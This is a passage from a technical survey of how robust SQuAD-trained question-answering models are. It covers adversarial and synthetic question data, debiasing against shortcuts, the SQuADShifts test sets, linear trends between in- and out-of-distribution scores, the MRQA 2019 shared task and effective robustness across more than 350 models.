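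The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Bartolo and colleagues also found that training on questions written against strong models transferred poorly to ordinary questions, and Kaushik and colleagues used only strong models. The studies disagree mainly about the effect of adding adversarial questions to existing data. Bartolo and colleagues saw no loss on SQuAD, but they added 10,000 to 30,000 questions to a training set of 87,599. Kaushik and colleagues added about 11,300 questions to a training set only twice as large as the addition, and tested on many more datasets.

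### Generating adversarial questions automatically

Questions that beat a strong model are slow and expensive to write. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) used AdversarialQA to train a program that writes more of them. The process has four steps:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Use one model to mark spans that are likely to be answers.
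3. Use BART, a model that generates text, to write a question for each span.
4. Discard doubtful pairs or correct their answers, for instance by checking whether several question-answering models trained from different random starts agree.

Given a passage about actors who played the Master, a villain in the television series *Doctor Who*, a question generator trained on SQuAD produced a question about who played him in a particular 2007 episode. A generator trained on AdversarialQA produced "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?", which requires the reader to compare two people named in the passage.

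The harder questions were also more often invalid. Of 30 questions sampled from the generator trained only on AdversarialQA, 23 were valid. Training the generator on a mixture of AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions raised this to 28.

Generated questions could not replace human-written ones. RoBERTa trained on 87,598 generated questions alone scored 44.1 F1 on the questions written against BERT, about the same as when it was trained on SQuAD (43.5). When trained on SQuAD and the human-written adversarial questions, it scored 65.3. But adding generated questions to the human-written ones raised the best score on AdversarialQA by 3.7 F1 and improved performance on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets.

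The researchers also had crowdworkers try to fool the finished models with new questions. Workers succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% against the best model trained without generated data. This is stronger evidence than a score on a fixed test, because the workers could look for new weaknesses after training had ended.

### Letting a weak model absorb the shortcut

Researchers don't need new training data if they can describe a shortcut well enough to build a model that uses only that shortcut. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train this weak model and freeze it. They train the main model in combination with the weak one, then test the main model alone.

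In the simplest version, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the products to sum to one. If the main model gives candidate $j$ the probability $p_j$ and the weak model gives it $b_j$, the combined probability is

$$\hat p_j = \frac{p_j\, b_j}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

The loss is $-\log \hat p_c$, where $c$ is the correct answer. Span prediction applies this loss once to the start of the span and once to the end.

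Suppose a passage has only two candidate answers. The weak model gives a probability of 0.8 to the one the shortcut favours and 0.2 to the other, while the main model gives 0.5 to each.

| | Shortcut is right | Shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's probability for the correct answer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Main model's probability for the correct answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Combined probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
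| Loss | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Without the weak model, the loss would be 0.69 in both cases. With it, the gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's log-odds has magnitude $1 - \hat p_c$, which is four times as large on the second example, where the shortcut fails, as on the first, where it works. To raise the combined probability of the correct answer to 0.8 on the second example, the main model alone has to give that answer a probability of about 0.94.

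This version can overcorrect. If the main model can predict when the weak model is likely to be wrong, it may learn to shift probability away from the shortcut's answer to cancel the weak model's contribution, and it will keep doing so when used alone. Clark and colleagues saw this happen in an artificial three-way task, so they also tried a "learned mixin", which multiplies $\log b_j$ by a factor $g(x)$ that the main model sets for each example. Setting $g(x)$ near zero switches the weak model off, which helps when the weak model is unreliable but also lets the main model rely on the shortcut again. A third version adds a penalty that discourages values of $g(x)$ near zero.

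For SQuAD, the weak model scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rarer words more weight, and can't distinguish between words in the same sentence. The main model, an updated BiDAF, never trains on AddSent's sentences, so it can't have learned their position or their fake answers. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training method | AddSent | AddOneSent | SQuAD development set |
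|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Less weight on examples the shortcut solves | 41.6 | 53.1 | 80.6 |
| Multiplied probabilities | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| Learned mixin | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 |

The learned mixin had no effect without the penalty, because the model set $g(x)$ to an average of only 0.13. With the penalty, $g(x)$ averaged 5.16, and the model scored more than nine points higher on AddSent than with ordinary training, but 4.7 points lower on SQuAD.

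The nine-point gain is probably an overestimate. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test results because they had no suitable development set. They also made the weak model ignore pronouns and numbers because AddSent's sentences never repeat those from the question. With a weak model that counted all words, the best AddSent score was 48.3 and the SQuAD score fell to 74.1. Simply multiplying the probabilities needs no penalty, and it gained 1.9 points on AddSent with the all-words model.

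The method also worked on a different shortcut. Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from TriviaQA's training data and tested on those questions. Their weak model received only the types of names in the passage. EM rose from 41.2 to 47.8, again with the penalty tuned on the test data. In a corresponding test on questions about people, the gain was 4.7 points.

They acknowledge as a limitation that the main model learns less from examples the shortcut already solves. Ideally, the model would learn to solve these examples another way, but this training only reduces their influence.

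### Whether debiased models rely less on shortcuts

A model can score better on a new dataset and still rely on a shortcut. Mikula and colleagues measured both new-dataset scores and shortcut reliance for BERT-base trained on SQuAD, gauging reliance by comparing accuracy on questions where a shortcut works and questions where it doesn't. They tried three methods, each aimed at one shortcut at a time: repeating examples from the rarer group until the two groups were equal, the learned mixin with its penalty, and confidence regularisation. Confidence regularisation trains a model to copy an ordinary model's probabilities, but with less confidence on examples that a shortcut solves.

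Repeating examples was the only method that consistently reduced reliance on the targeted shortcut. The learned mixin reduced it most on average, but often lowered accuracy on SQuAD. The effects on other datasets were quite different. The table shows the change in F1, averaged over six targeted shortcuts.

| Method | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating examples | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
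| Learned mixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |

The method that most reduced reliance on shortcuts had the worst scores. Confidence regularisation improved scores, but mostly on one dataset. When Mikula and colleagues used it against the distance shortcut, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but reliance on that shortcut also rose by 1.1 points, so something other than reduced reliance must have caused the improvement.

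One possible explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts, so a model can do better on a new dataset while still relying on a shortcut. Mikula and colleagues found evidence of this sharing when they trained RoBERTa-large on other question-answering datasets. Every shortcut that a SQuAD-trained model used also appeared in at least one of the new models.

These results don't rule out larger gains from careful tuning. The learned mixin's effect on Natural Questions ranged from −6.4 to −21.4 points depending on the shortcut, and the loss was smallest for the shortcut the researchers had used to tune its settings. They also used different weak models and a weaker penalty than Clark and colleagues had on AddSent. But tuning for every shortcut would be slow, since the learned mixin took about 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary model and confidence regularisation about four times as long.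 Reducing reliance on one shortcut also tended to increase reliance on others.

Training on AdversarialQA did better by this measure, although its questions don't target any particular shortcut. Among the RoBERTa-large models trained on datasets other than SQuAD, only the AdversarialQA model relied less than the SQuAD model on every shortcut that the SQuAD model used more than people did. In 2025, Štefánik and colleagues found a smaller advantage. The AdversarialQA model's accuracy dropped by an average of 2.8% where a shortcut didn't work, compared with 3.2% for a model trained on SQuAD, and the AdversarialQA model still relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts they examined.

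## The same procedure applied to new kinds of text

Most of the tests described so far use passages or questions designed to make models fail. Performance can also drop on ordinary text that isn't from Wikipedia. To measure this effect, Miller and colleagues repeated the 2016 SQuAD procedure on four sources and tested over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. The models' F1 scores fell little on new Wikipedia articles and newspaper articles, but fell by an average of 14.0 points on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

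### Changing only the source of the passages

A SQuAD-trained model may do badly on NewsQA because the text is news or because the datasets differ in other ways. NewsQA's question writers had not seen the article, its articles are much longer than SQuAD's paragraphs, and people also score about ten points lower on it than on SQuAD.

Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the procedure fixed. They obtained the original SQuAD code from its creators and used the same task page, instructions and worker requirements. They raised the pay from $9 to $9.60 an hour for inflation and sampled passages to match the character lengths of SQuAD's. The four resulting test sets, called SQuADShifts, differ mainly in where the text came from.

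| Test set | Source | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | Unused articles from SQuAD's list of 10,000, as they stood around June 2016 | 48 | 7,938 |
| New York Times | Articles from 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016, each with its title | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

In one New York Times passage, the writer remembers the large families in the neighbourhood and says their own family could almost have fielded a baseball team. One question is how many kids Robert F. Kennedy had, and the passage contains the answer, "11".

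The procedure still differed from the 2016 one in a few ways. Workers wrote questions for at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. Those who supplied extra answers were advised to spend one minute per question, up from 24 seconds. Newspaper paragraphs are short, so the researchers joined some together.

The new Wikipedia set controls for changes in how workers did the task. It has the same kind of text as SQuAD, so if models score about the same on both, those changes matter little. A much larger drop on Reddit or Amazon must then come from the text or from the questions people ask about it.

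### Three reasons for a change in score

Let $F_S$ be a model's F1 on the old test set $S$, and $F_{S'}$ its F1 on a new one. Each test set is a sample from a much larger population of questions that the same procedure could have produced, $D$ for the old set and $D'$ for the new one. The drop in F1 is then the sum of three gaps:

$$F_S - F_{S'} = \underbrace{(F_S - F_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(F_D - F_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(F_{D'} - F_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

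Miller and colleagues write the same equation with losses and call the last term the generalization gap.

The adaptivity gap comes from reusing a test set. The answers to SQuAD's test questions are secret, but for years teams submitted models, saw the scores and built on the designs that did best. Some of those designs may have suited these 9,533 questions by luck, in which case their scores overstate how well they would do on new ones. The distribution gap is the effect of changing the kind of text. The sampling gap depends on which questions happened to be in the new set, and an ordinary confidence interval shows how large it is likely to be.

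A test measures only the sum of the three. The table shows how to separate them for BERT-Large Baseline, a leaderboard entry that scored 92.7 F1 on the old test set.

| | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| Drop from the old test set | 1.9 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Drop from new Wikipedia | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |

The adaptivity gap depends only on the model and the old test set, so it is the same in every column. Subtracting the drop on new Wikipedia from the drop on Amazon cancels it, leaving $11.9 - 1.9 = 10.0$ points for the move from Wikipedia to product reviews. The 95% confidence intervals for the two new scores extend only about half to two thirds of a point either side, so sampling error can explain very little of this difference. The same subtraction for newspaper text gives a result close to zero.

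The 1.9-point drop on new Wikipedia passages is harder to attribute to one cause. It could come from overfitting to the old test set, sampling, or the small changes in procedure.

### Whether models had overfitted the old test set

On average, models scored 1.5 F1 points lower on new Wikipedia passages than on the old test set. Miller and colleagues found that a plot of new scores against old formed a straight line, with each extra point on the old set corresponding to 0.92 points on the new one. If years of reuse had inflated the old scores, the line should have flattened towards the top, because the newest models would have gained on the old questions without gaining as much on the new ones.

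Because that slope is slightly below 1, strong models lost more than weak ones. XLNet, the best model in the study, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while a version of BiDAF fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. A more likely cause than mild overfitting is that the new reference answers are a little harder to match. The trained human annotators' scores also fell, from 95.1 to 92.4, and they can't have overfitted a test set through leaderboard feedback. When the researchers checked the new Wikipedia set by hand, removing 85 questions and faulty answers to 444 others, the models' scores rose by an average of 0.86 points.

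Scores on SQuAD's development and test sets matched closely for all but three submissions, although the development set had seemed even more at risk because its answers are public and teams constantly use it to choose between versions of a model. The exceptions, XLNet-123++ and two versions of Common-sense Governed BERT-123, had trained on the development set. This inflated their development scores but gave XLNet-123++ little advantage elsewhere. It scored the same as the similarly named XLNet-123 on the hidden test set, within 0.1 points of it on three of the four new sets, and 1.5 points higher on Amazon.

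### People and models on informal text

The table gives the average drop from the original SQuAD scores.

| Test set | Models, F1 | Models, EM | Trained people, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 |

The trained people were three of the study's authors, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each first answered 500 questions from the training set and compared their answers with the reference answers to learn SQuAD's answer style. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from the original development set.

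People's scores fell by nearly the same amount on Reddit and Amazon passages as on new Wikipedia passages, so the informal text itself seems to have had almost no effect on them. The passages must therefore contain what a reader needs to answer the questions. The people tested were three researchers who know SQuAD well, so they are not typical readers, and their individual scores have margins of error of more than a point. But their practice with the answer style doesn't explain why their scores fell less than the models' did, because the models had learned the same style in training.

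XLNet did far worse on newspaper text than expected from its other scores. Its F1 fell from 95.1 to 84.4 and its EM from 89.9 to 50.9, moving it from first to 102nd on EM. XLNet-123 scored 92.8 F1 and 86.0 EM on the same questions, so the XLNet design can't be the whole explanation. Miller and colleagues suspected that unusual characters in the articles were the cause, but the drop remained after they standardised the characters and punctuation.

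The 49.1% of XLNet's answers that were not exact matches must have had an average F1 of $(84.4 - 50.9)/0.491$, or about 68, compared with about 49 for XLNet-123. XLNet was therefore probably finding the right place in the passage but often starting or ending the span at the wrong word. Someone who had tested only the top model on the leaderboard would have concluded that news is much harder for SQuAD models than it is.

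### A nearly straight line between old and new scores

A model's SQuAD score predicts its score on each new set well. Each slope below is the average number of F1 points models gained on the new set for each extra point on SQuAD. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new scores that the fitted line explains.

| Test set | Slope | $R^2$ | Slope, probit scale | $R^2$, probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
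| New Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The slope of 1.36 suggests that better models are closing the gap on Amazon reviews, but as with AddSent, this advantage disappears on the probit scale. That scale replaces each score $x$, written as a fraction, with $\Phi^{-1}(x)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $x$ of the area to its left. BERT-Large Baseline lost 11.9 points on Amazon and BiDAF lost 21.0, but the two drops are almost equal after the conversion:

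$$\Phi^{-1}(0.927) - \Phi^{-1}(0.808) \approx 0.58, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(0.772) - \Phi^{-1}(0.562) \approx 0.59$$

On this scale, BERT answers more questions correctly on both kinds of text but is no more robust to the change than BiDAF.

The line is less reliable for individual models, especially weak ones. RQA+IDR and OTF spelling, two entries near the bottom of the leaderboard, scored 71.4 and 72.0 on SQuAD but 59.5 and 47.0 on Amazon.

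Later models have also shown a linear relationship between performance on SQuAD and on SQuADShifts. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes span-prediction models built from 11 pretrained language models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. After training on SQuAD, they all fell on the same line, even though their pretraining data differed.

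This regularity lets researchers estimate a model's score on a new kind of text without anyone marking its answers. They measure agreement between two models by computing the F1 between their answers, treating one model's answers as the reference. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that agreement on Amazon reviews rises almost linearly with agreement on SQuAD, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. When the models' true scores also follow a line, the two lines tend to have almost the same slope and intercept. A researcher can therefore fit the agreement line using unlabelled reviews, then use it to predict a model's score on reviews from its SQuAD score. In the 2024 experiments, one version of this method had an average error of 3.6% on both Reddit and Amazon. The method fails if the models' mistakes are too similar, so the researchers had to start each model's output layer from different random values.

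The line may not apply to models trained on other questions. *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering* (2023) reports that a model trained on generated data scored 79.5 F1 on SQuAD and 72.4 on Amazon reviews. Five leaderboard models with almost the same SQuAD score reached only 56.7 to 60.1 on Amazon, although they were older designs. But the same study's model trained on real SQuAD data still did better on Amazon, scoring 79.9, despite a larger drop from its SQuAD score of 90.4.

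### What the line reveals about shortcuts

A straight-line relationship between the scores shows that whatever improves SQuAD scores also tends to improve scores on the new text, but not that the improvement comes from better reading. SQuADShifts workers, like SQuAD's, wrote their questions with the passage in front of them, so many of the questions probably reuse its words. A model that matches words and answer types can do the same on a product review, and better matching could raise both scores as easily as better reading.

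Models that score similarly on ordinary text can score differently when passages contain misleading sentences. Miller and colleagues found a looser linear fit on AddSent and AddOneSent than on any of the four new sets. On AddOneSent, the line explained only 79% of the variation in F1.

Models that work in very different ways can also fall on the same line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines in several image classification tasks. Deep neural networks fell on the same line as nearest-neighbour methods, which label an image by looking up the most similar training images. One exception was a test on tissue samples from a new hospital, where models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

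In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do worse on new data when training labels contain errors and the data has many irrelevant features. They found that this can also happen when a shortcut crowds out the features that matter. The linear trends on SQuADShifts were therefore found for particular models and texts, and other changes of text may not show the same trend.

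A model's SQuAD score gives some indication of how much it relies on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten SQuAD-trained models by SQuAD score and again by how little they relied on shortcuts. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.70, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The study did not use SQuADShifts, but because SQuADShifts ranks models almost as SQuAD does, it can't add much to what the SQuAD score already shows about shortcuts.

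### Explanations that account for little of the drop

Reddit and Amazon might simply have more of the questions that models already find hard. To test this, Miller and colleagues divided SQuAD's development questions into categories and measured each model's F1 in each one. They then predicted its score on a new set by averaging these F1 scores in the new set's proportions:

$$\hat F = \sum_t q_t F_t$$

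Here $F_t$ is the model's SQuAD score on category $t$ and $q_t$ is the category's share of the new set. In the paper's example, a model scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places. If each category makes up half of SQuAD, the model averages 87.5. If places make up 70% of a new set, the predicted score is 82.5, so the different mix of categories would explain a drop of five points.

The actual mix of answer types in the new test sets explained much less than the full drop in the models' scores. The mix varies somewhat, with more names of people in the New York Times set and more adjective phrases in the Amazon set. But on Reddit, where models lost 14.0 points on average, it predicted a loss of only two or three points. Syntactic divergence, Rajpurkar and colleagues' measure of how much a question's structure differs from that of the sentence containing the answer, predicted a loss of 1.9 points.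 Small differences in the number of words and sentences per passage did not explain the drop either.

Miller and colleagues then labelled 192 questions from each set by hand, using the reasoning categories from the first SQuAD paper. The share that needed world knowledge to connect the question's wording to the passage was 8.3% in SQuAD, 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon. If models scored 20 points lower on such questions, the increase of 12 percentage points on Reddit would lower the overall score by only 2.4 points, too little to explain the drop. Together, the reasoning categories predicted almost no change in scores. Questions that need several sentences can't explain the pattern either, because they made up 16.7% of both the Amazon and New York Times samples, and the drop on the New York Times was small.

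These predictions assume that a category is equally hard in every kind of text. A question that needs world knowledge may be much harder when it is about a kitchen gadget than when it is about a European institution, and the calculation does not account for this. Some category scores are also imprecise, since 8.3% of 192 is only 16 questions. The results therefore rule out a change in the mix of questions as the main cause, but not a change in difficulty within each category.

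Bad questions and wrong answers don't explain the drop on Amazon. The researchers checked 1,839 Amazon questions on which the workers had disagreed, and removed 46 questions, along with faulty answers to 282 others. The models' average score was 0.09 points lower on the cleaned set than on the original set.

Agreement between workers was more informative. Models lost proportionally less on questions where all the workers had marked the same answer, so part of the difficulty may lie in ambiguous questions or ones with no obvious answer span. In one example displayed on Hugging Face, an Amazon reviewer calls a lipstick holder "not too big and not too small". Asked what size the holder is, two workers marked that whole phrase, but the third left out the first "not". A model that made the same mistake would get full marks for an answer with the opposite meaning. Opinions and descriptions like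 this one often have less clear boundaries than names or dates.

Miller and colleagues left open why models handle newspaper articles so much better than Reddit posts and reviews. Models may see too little informal writing in pretraining. The 2024 experiments count somewhat against this explanation, because some of the models had Reddit posts in their pretraining data, yet all the models fell on the same line. The researchers suspect that the models' pretraining data was too similar overall to produce different lines, so the experiments don't settle the question.

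Tweets, another kind of informal text, have also proved difficult. *TWEETQA* (2019) reports that BERT scored far below people on questions about tweets, and well below the best score possible using only words copied from the tweet, so having to copy its answers doesn't fully explain BERT's difficulty. But the workers who created the dataset could answer in their own words, so it differs from SQuAD in more than its source of text. Unlike SQuADShifts, it therefore can't isolate the effect of informal language.

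## Tests on other question-answering datasets

Researchers often test SQuAD models on existing datasets, such as NewsQA or Natural Questions. This saves them from collecting new questions, but the datasets differ from SQuAD in many ways, so a lower score has several possible causes. In large comparisons, a fine-tuned model's SQuAD score largely predicted its average score on other datasets, and scores on some popular test sets were almost unrelated to how much a model relied on shortcuts.

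### What changes from one dataset to another

When a model trained on SQuAD is tested on SearchQA, the text changes from encyclopedia paragraphs to search-result snippets, and the questions change from ones written by people looking at the passage to quiz clues. The labels are also noisier, because nobody checked that the snippets support the answer. Answer length can change too, from an average of 3 words in SQuAD to 14 in QuAC, a set of questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles.

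*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* trained a BERT-base model on each of five datasets and tested each model on all five. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Test set | Model trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Model trained on the test set's own dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Natural Questions | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| TriviaQA | 46.7 | 58.7 |
| NewsQA | 41.1 | 60.1 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 33.3 |

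The SQuAD model scored 55 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD. Training on a different dataset accounts for only about 13 of those points, because a model trained on QuAC scored only 33.3 on it. The rest reflects how hard QuAC was for any BERT-base model in this experiment, which left out the earlier turns of each conversation. The gap between the SQuAD model and a model trained on the test dataset was largest on Natural Questions, at 25 points.

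Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their best F1 on NewsQA was 66.6, about 25 points below the same model's in-distribution score. The four English speakers tested by Trischler and colleagues scored only 69.4 on NewsQA, so much of the gap probably comes from the dataset rather than from the model, although the two scores may not cover the same questions.

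In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) tried to identify which differences between datasets matter most. They trained BERT-base on 75,000 examples from one large dataset at a time, so that training set size could not explain the results, and measured exact match (EM) on the others.

| Trained on | Tested on | EM | EM after training on the test set's own dataset | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
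| SearchQA | TriviaQA with Google snippets | 53.2 | 60.7 | Very little |
| NewsQA | SQuAD | 60.4 | 78.0 | News or Wikipedia |
| SQuAD | NewsQA | 31.8 | 46.0 | Wikipedia or news |
| SQuAD | SearchQA | 8.4 | 52.2 | Both text and questions |
| HotpotQA | WikiHop | 10.2 | 52.9 | Form of the question |

Models lost the least performance when the training and test datasets had similar text and questions, as with two sets of trivia questions answered from search snippets. The last row is more surprising because HotpotQA and WikiHop both use Wikipedia and require readers to combine several paragraphs. But a WikiHop question consists only of an entity's name and a relation, a form that does not appear in training data made up of ordinary questions.

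Talmor and Berant also tested models on the same trivia questions with two kinds of text, which nearly isolates the effect of the text. They trained BERT and DocQA, an older model by Clark and Gardner, on SQuAD. BERT outscored DocQA by 12.5 points when the text came from Wikipedia but by only 5.8 when it came from Google snippets. BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so familiarity with the text may explain part of its apparent ability to generalise.

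### The MRQA 2019 shared task

Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) organised a competition, the *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, to test how well models generalise when trained on several datasets. Participants could train on SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The organisers ranked systems by their average F1 on twelve other datasets. They released some development data for six of those twelve and kept even the names of the other six secret until the end.

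The MRQA organizers first converted all 18 datasets to one format. Every answer had to be a span of the passage, and they cut passages to 800 tokens. For multiple-choice datasets such as RACE, they removed the wrong options, which can leave a question with more than one reasonable answer. They also dropped Natural Questions queries without a short answer, and gave models the paragraph containing the answer instead of the whole article. Scores on the MRQA versions are therefore not comparable with those on the originals.

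Ten teams entered. D-Net, from the Chinese company Baidu, won with an average F1 of 72.5. The organisers' BERT-Large model scored 61.8.

| Held-out dataset | What the model reads | BERT-Large | D-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia sentences, with questions made from templates | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| QAST | Transcripts of lectures | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| MCTest | Children's stories | 72.2 | 80.8 |
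| QAMR | Single Wikipedia sentences | 67.4 | 76.1 |
| BioProcess | A biology textbook | 63.6 | 75.6 |
| BioASQ | Abstracts of biomedical papers | 66.6 | 75.3 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Web snippets, with questions that combine facts | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| TextbookQA | School science lessons | 53.2 | 67.6 |
| TREC | Wikipedia articles | 53.6 | 66.8 |
| DuoRC | Film plots, with questions based on a different summary | 55.1 | 66.6 |
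| DROP | Wikipedia, with questions about quantities | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| RACE | English exams for Chinese pupils | 41.4 | 53.5 |

Fisch and colleagues report no human scores, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap to 100 a better model could close.

Better pretraining brought most of the improvement. The top three systems all used XLNet instead of BERT, and D-Net combined it with a second pretrained model, ERNIE 2.0. Methods aimed specifically at generalisation helped less. To remove features peculiar to one dataset, one team trained a second network to predict which dataset an example came from, and trained the main model to make that prediction impossible. The method raised BERT-Base's average score by 1.9 points but BERT-Large's by only 0.4.

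Fine-tuning on examples from the target dataset also helped less than using a stronger model. Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT-Large model on the development data available for six datasets (674 to 2,948 examples each). This raised its average F1 by 4.6 points, less than half of D-Net's original 11.5-point lead over it on those datasets. The fine-tuned model caught up with D-Net only on RelationExtraction, whose templates cover few relations.

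The competition did not include a model trained on SQuAD alone, so its results can't show what the other five training sets added. Talmor and Berant compared a mixture of datasets with SQuAD alone. They trained BERT-base on 15,000 examples from each of five datasets, which kept the total at 75,000, and tested it on five smaller datasets it had not seen. The mixture averaged 20.7 EM and SQuAD alone averaged 13.1, but SQuAD was at a disadvantage because three of the five test sets use web snippets, as do two of the sets in the mixture. Picking the best single training set for each test after seeing the results would have averaged 21.1, only slightly more than the mixture, which did not require that choice.

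Adding more data of the same kinds helped less. When Talmor and Berant increased the mixture from 37,000 to 375,000 examples, average EM rose from 19.1 to 22.5. They report an average improvement of 26%, but more than half of that figure comes from DROP, where EM rose from 6.3 to 11.3.

### Effective robustness

In the shared task, the systems that did best on the held-out datasets also did best on the six training datasets. D-Net beat the BERT-Large model by 7.8 points on the latter, so its higher score elsewhere could simply mean that it was better at question answering in general. Effective robustness is a measure that separates the two. It is the difference between a model's OOD score and the score that its in-distribution performance predicts:

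$$\rho(f) = \text{OOD}(f) - \beta\big(\text{ID}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a trend fitted to ordinary fine-tuned models. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* that this trend is nearly linear on a logit scale, which replaces a score $x$, written as a fraction, with $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Like the probit scale, the logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

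Suppose, hypothetically, that moving from SQuAD to other datasets divides the odds $x/(1-x)$ by four, where $x$ is F1 as a fraction. A model with 80 F1 on SQuAD has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 1 to 1, giving a predicted F1 of 50. A model with 90 F1 has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 2.25 to 1, giving a predicted F1 of about 69.

| | SQuAD F1 | Predicted F1 elsewhere | Actual F1 elsewhere | Effective robustness |
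|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Model B | 90 | 69 | 69 | 0 |

Model A is more robust in this sense because its performance drops less than its SQuAD score predicts. Model B still answers more questions correctly on the new datasets, so most users would prefer it.

### A comparison of more than 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues measured effective robustness for more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD 1.1 as the in-distribution dataset and 15 others as out-of-distribution datasets. Four of these were the SQuADShifts sets, which were built by repeating SQuAD's procedure on new text, and the other eleven came from the MRQA shared task.

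Most of the variations tested made no difference to effective robustness. Encoders such as BERT, decoders such as GPT-2 (which generate text one token at a time) and models that combine the two, such as T5, all followed the same trend when they predicted spans after full training on SQuAD. Among BERT and GPT-2 models of different sizes, size was not strongly related to effective robustness either. Larger models did better on other datasets, but by about as much as their SQuAD scores predicted. Adapters and similar methods, which train only a small share of the parameters, also had no clear effect.

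FreeLB and RXF, which alter word vectors during training instead of adding new text, also brought no benefit. FreeLB searches for the most harmful change, whereas RXF adds random noise and penalises the model if the noise changes its output probabilities. Earlier work had compared each method with only a few models and had not tested question answering extensively. The methods probably didn't help because they protect against tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word, whereas datasets built from film plots or product reviews contain different words and different kinds of question.

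Models with no SQuAD training scored higher on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. This was true of both zero-shot inference, where the model sees only the passage and the question, and in-context learning, where the prompt also includes a few solved examples but the model's weights stay the same.

The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets, so the large gain from fine-tuning did not carry over. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), which covers several language tasks, is more favourable to in-context learning. It found that large models using in-context learning did better on OOD examples, while small fine-tuned models did better on in-distribution ones.

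The averages also hide differences between datasets. On SearchQA, higher SQuAD scores brought unusually small gains, and most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage. GPT-J and the largest OPT model were exceptions. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD, then quickly.

### Why more fine-tuning can cost robustness

Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-style models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. As the number grew, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. They explain the fall by arguing that fine-tuning can make a model too specialised. A model that has never trained on SQuAD can't have learned habits that help only on that dataset, such as preferring very short answers. Each SQuAD example used in training gives a model more opportunity to learn them.

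A model's effective robustness can fall even as its scores on other datasets improve. If Model A trained for longer and reached 90 F1 on SQuAD and 70 elsewhere, its effective robustness would fall from 8 to about 1, although its score elsewhere would have risen by 12 points.

Span-prediction models trained on only a few examples fell on roughly the same trend as those trained on all of SQuAD, so the number of examples doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness. The more robust few-shot models used prompt fine-tuning, which adds no new output layer and trains the model to write the answer as text. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that this preserves some of the robustness the model had before fine-tuning. The most robust of these models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, were also larger than the other few-shot models, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect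 of size.

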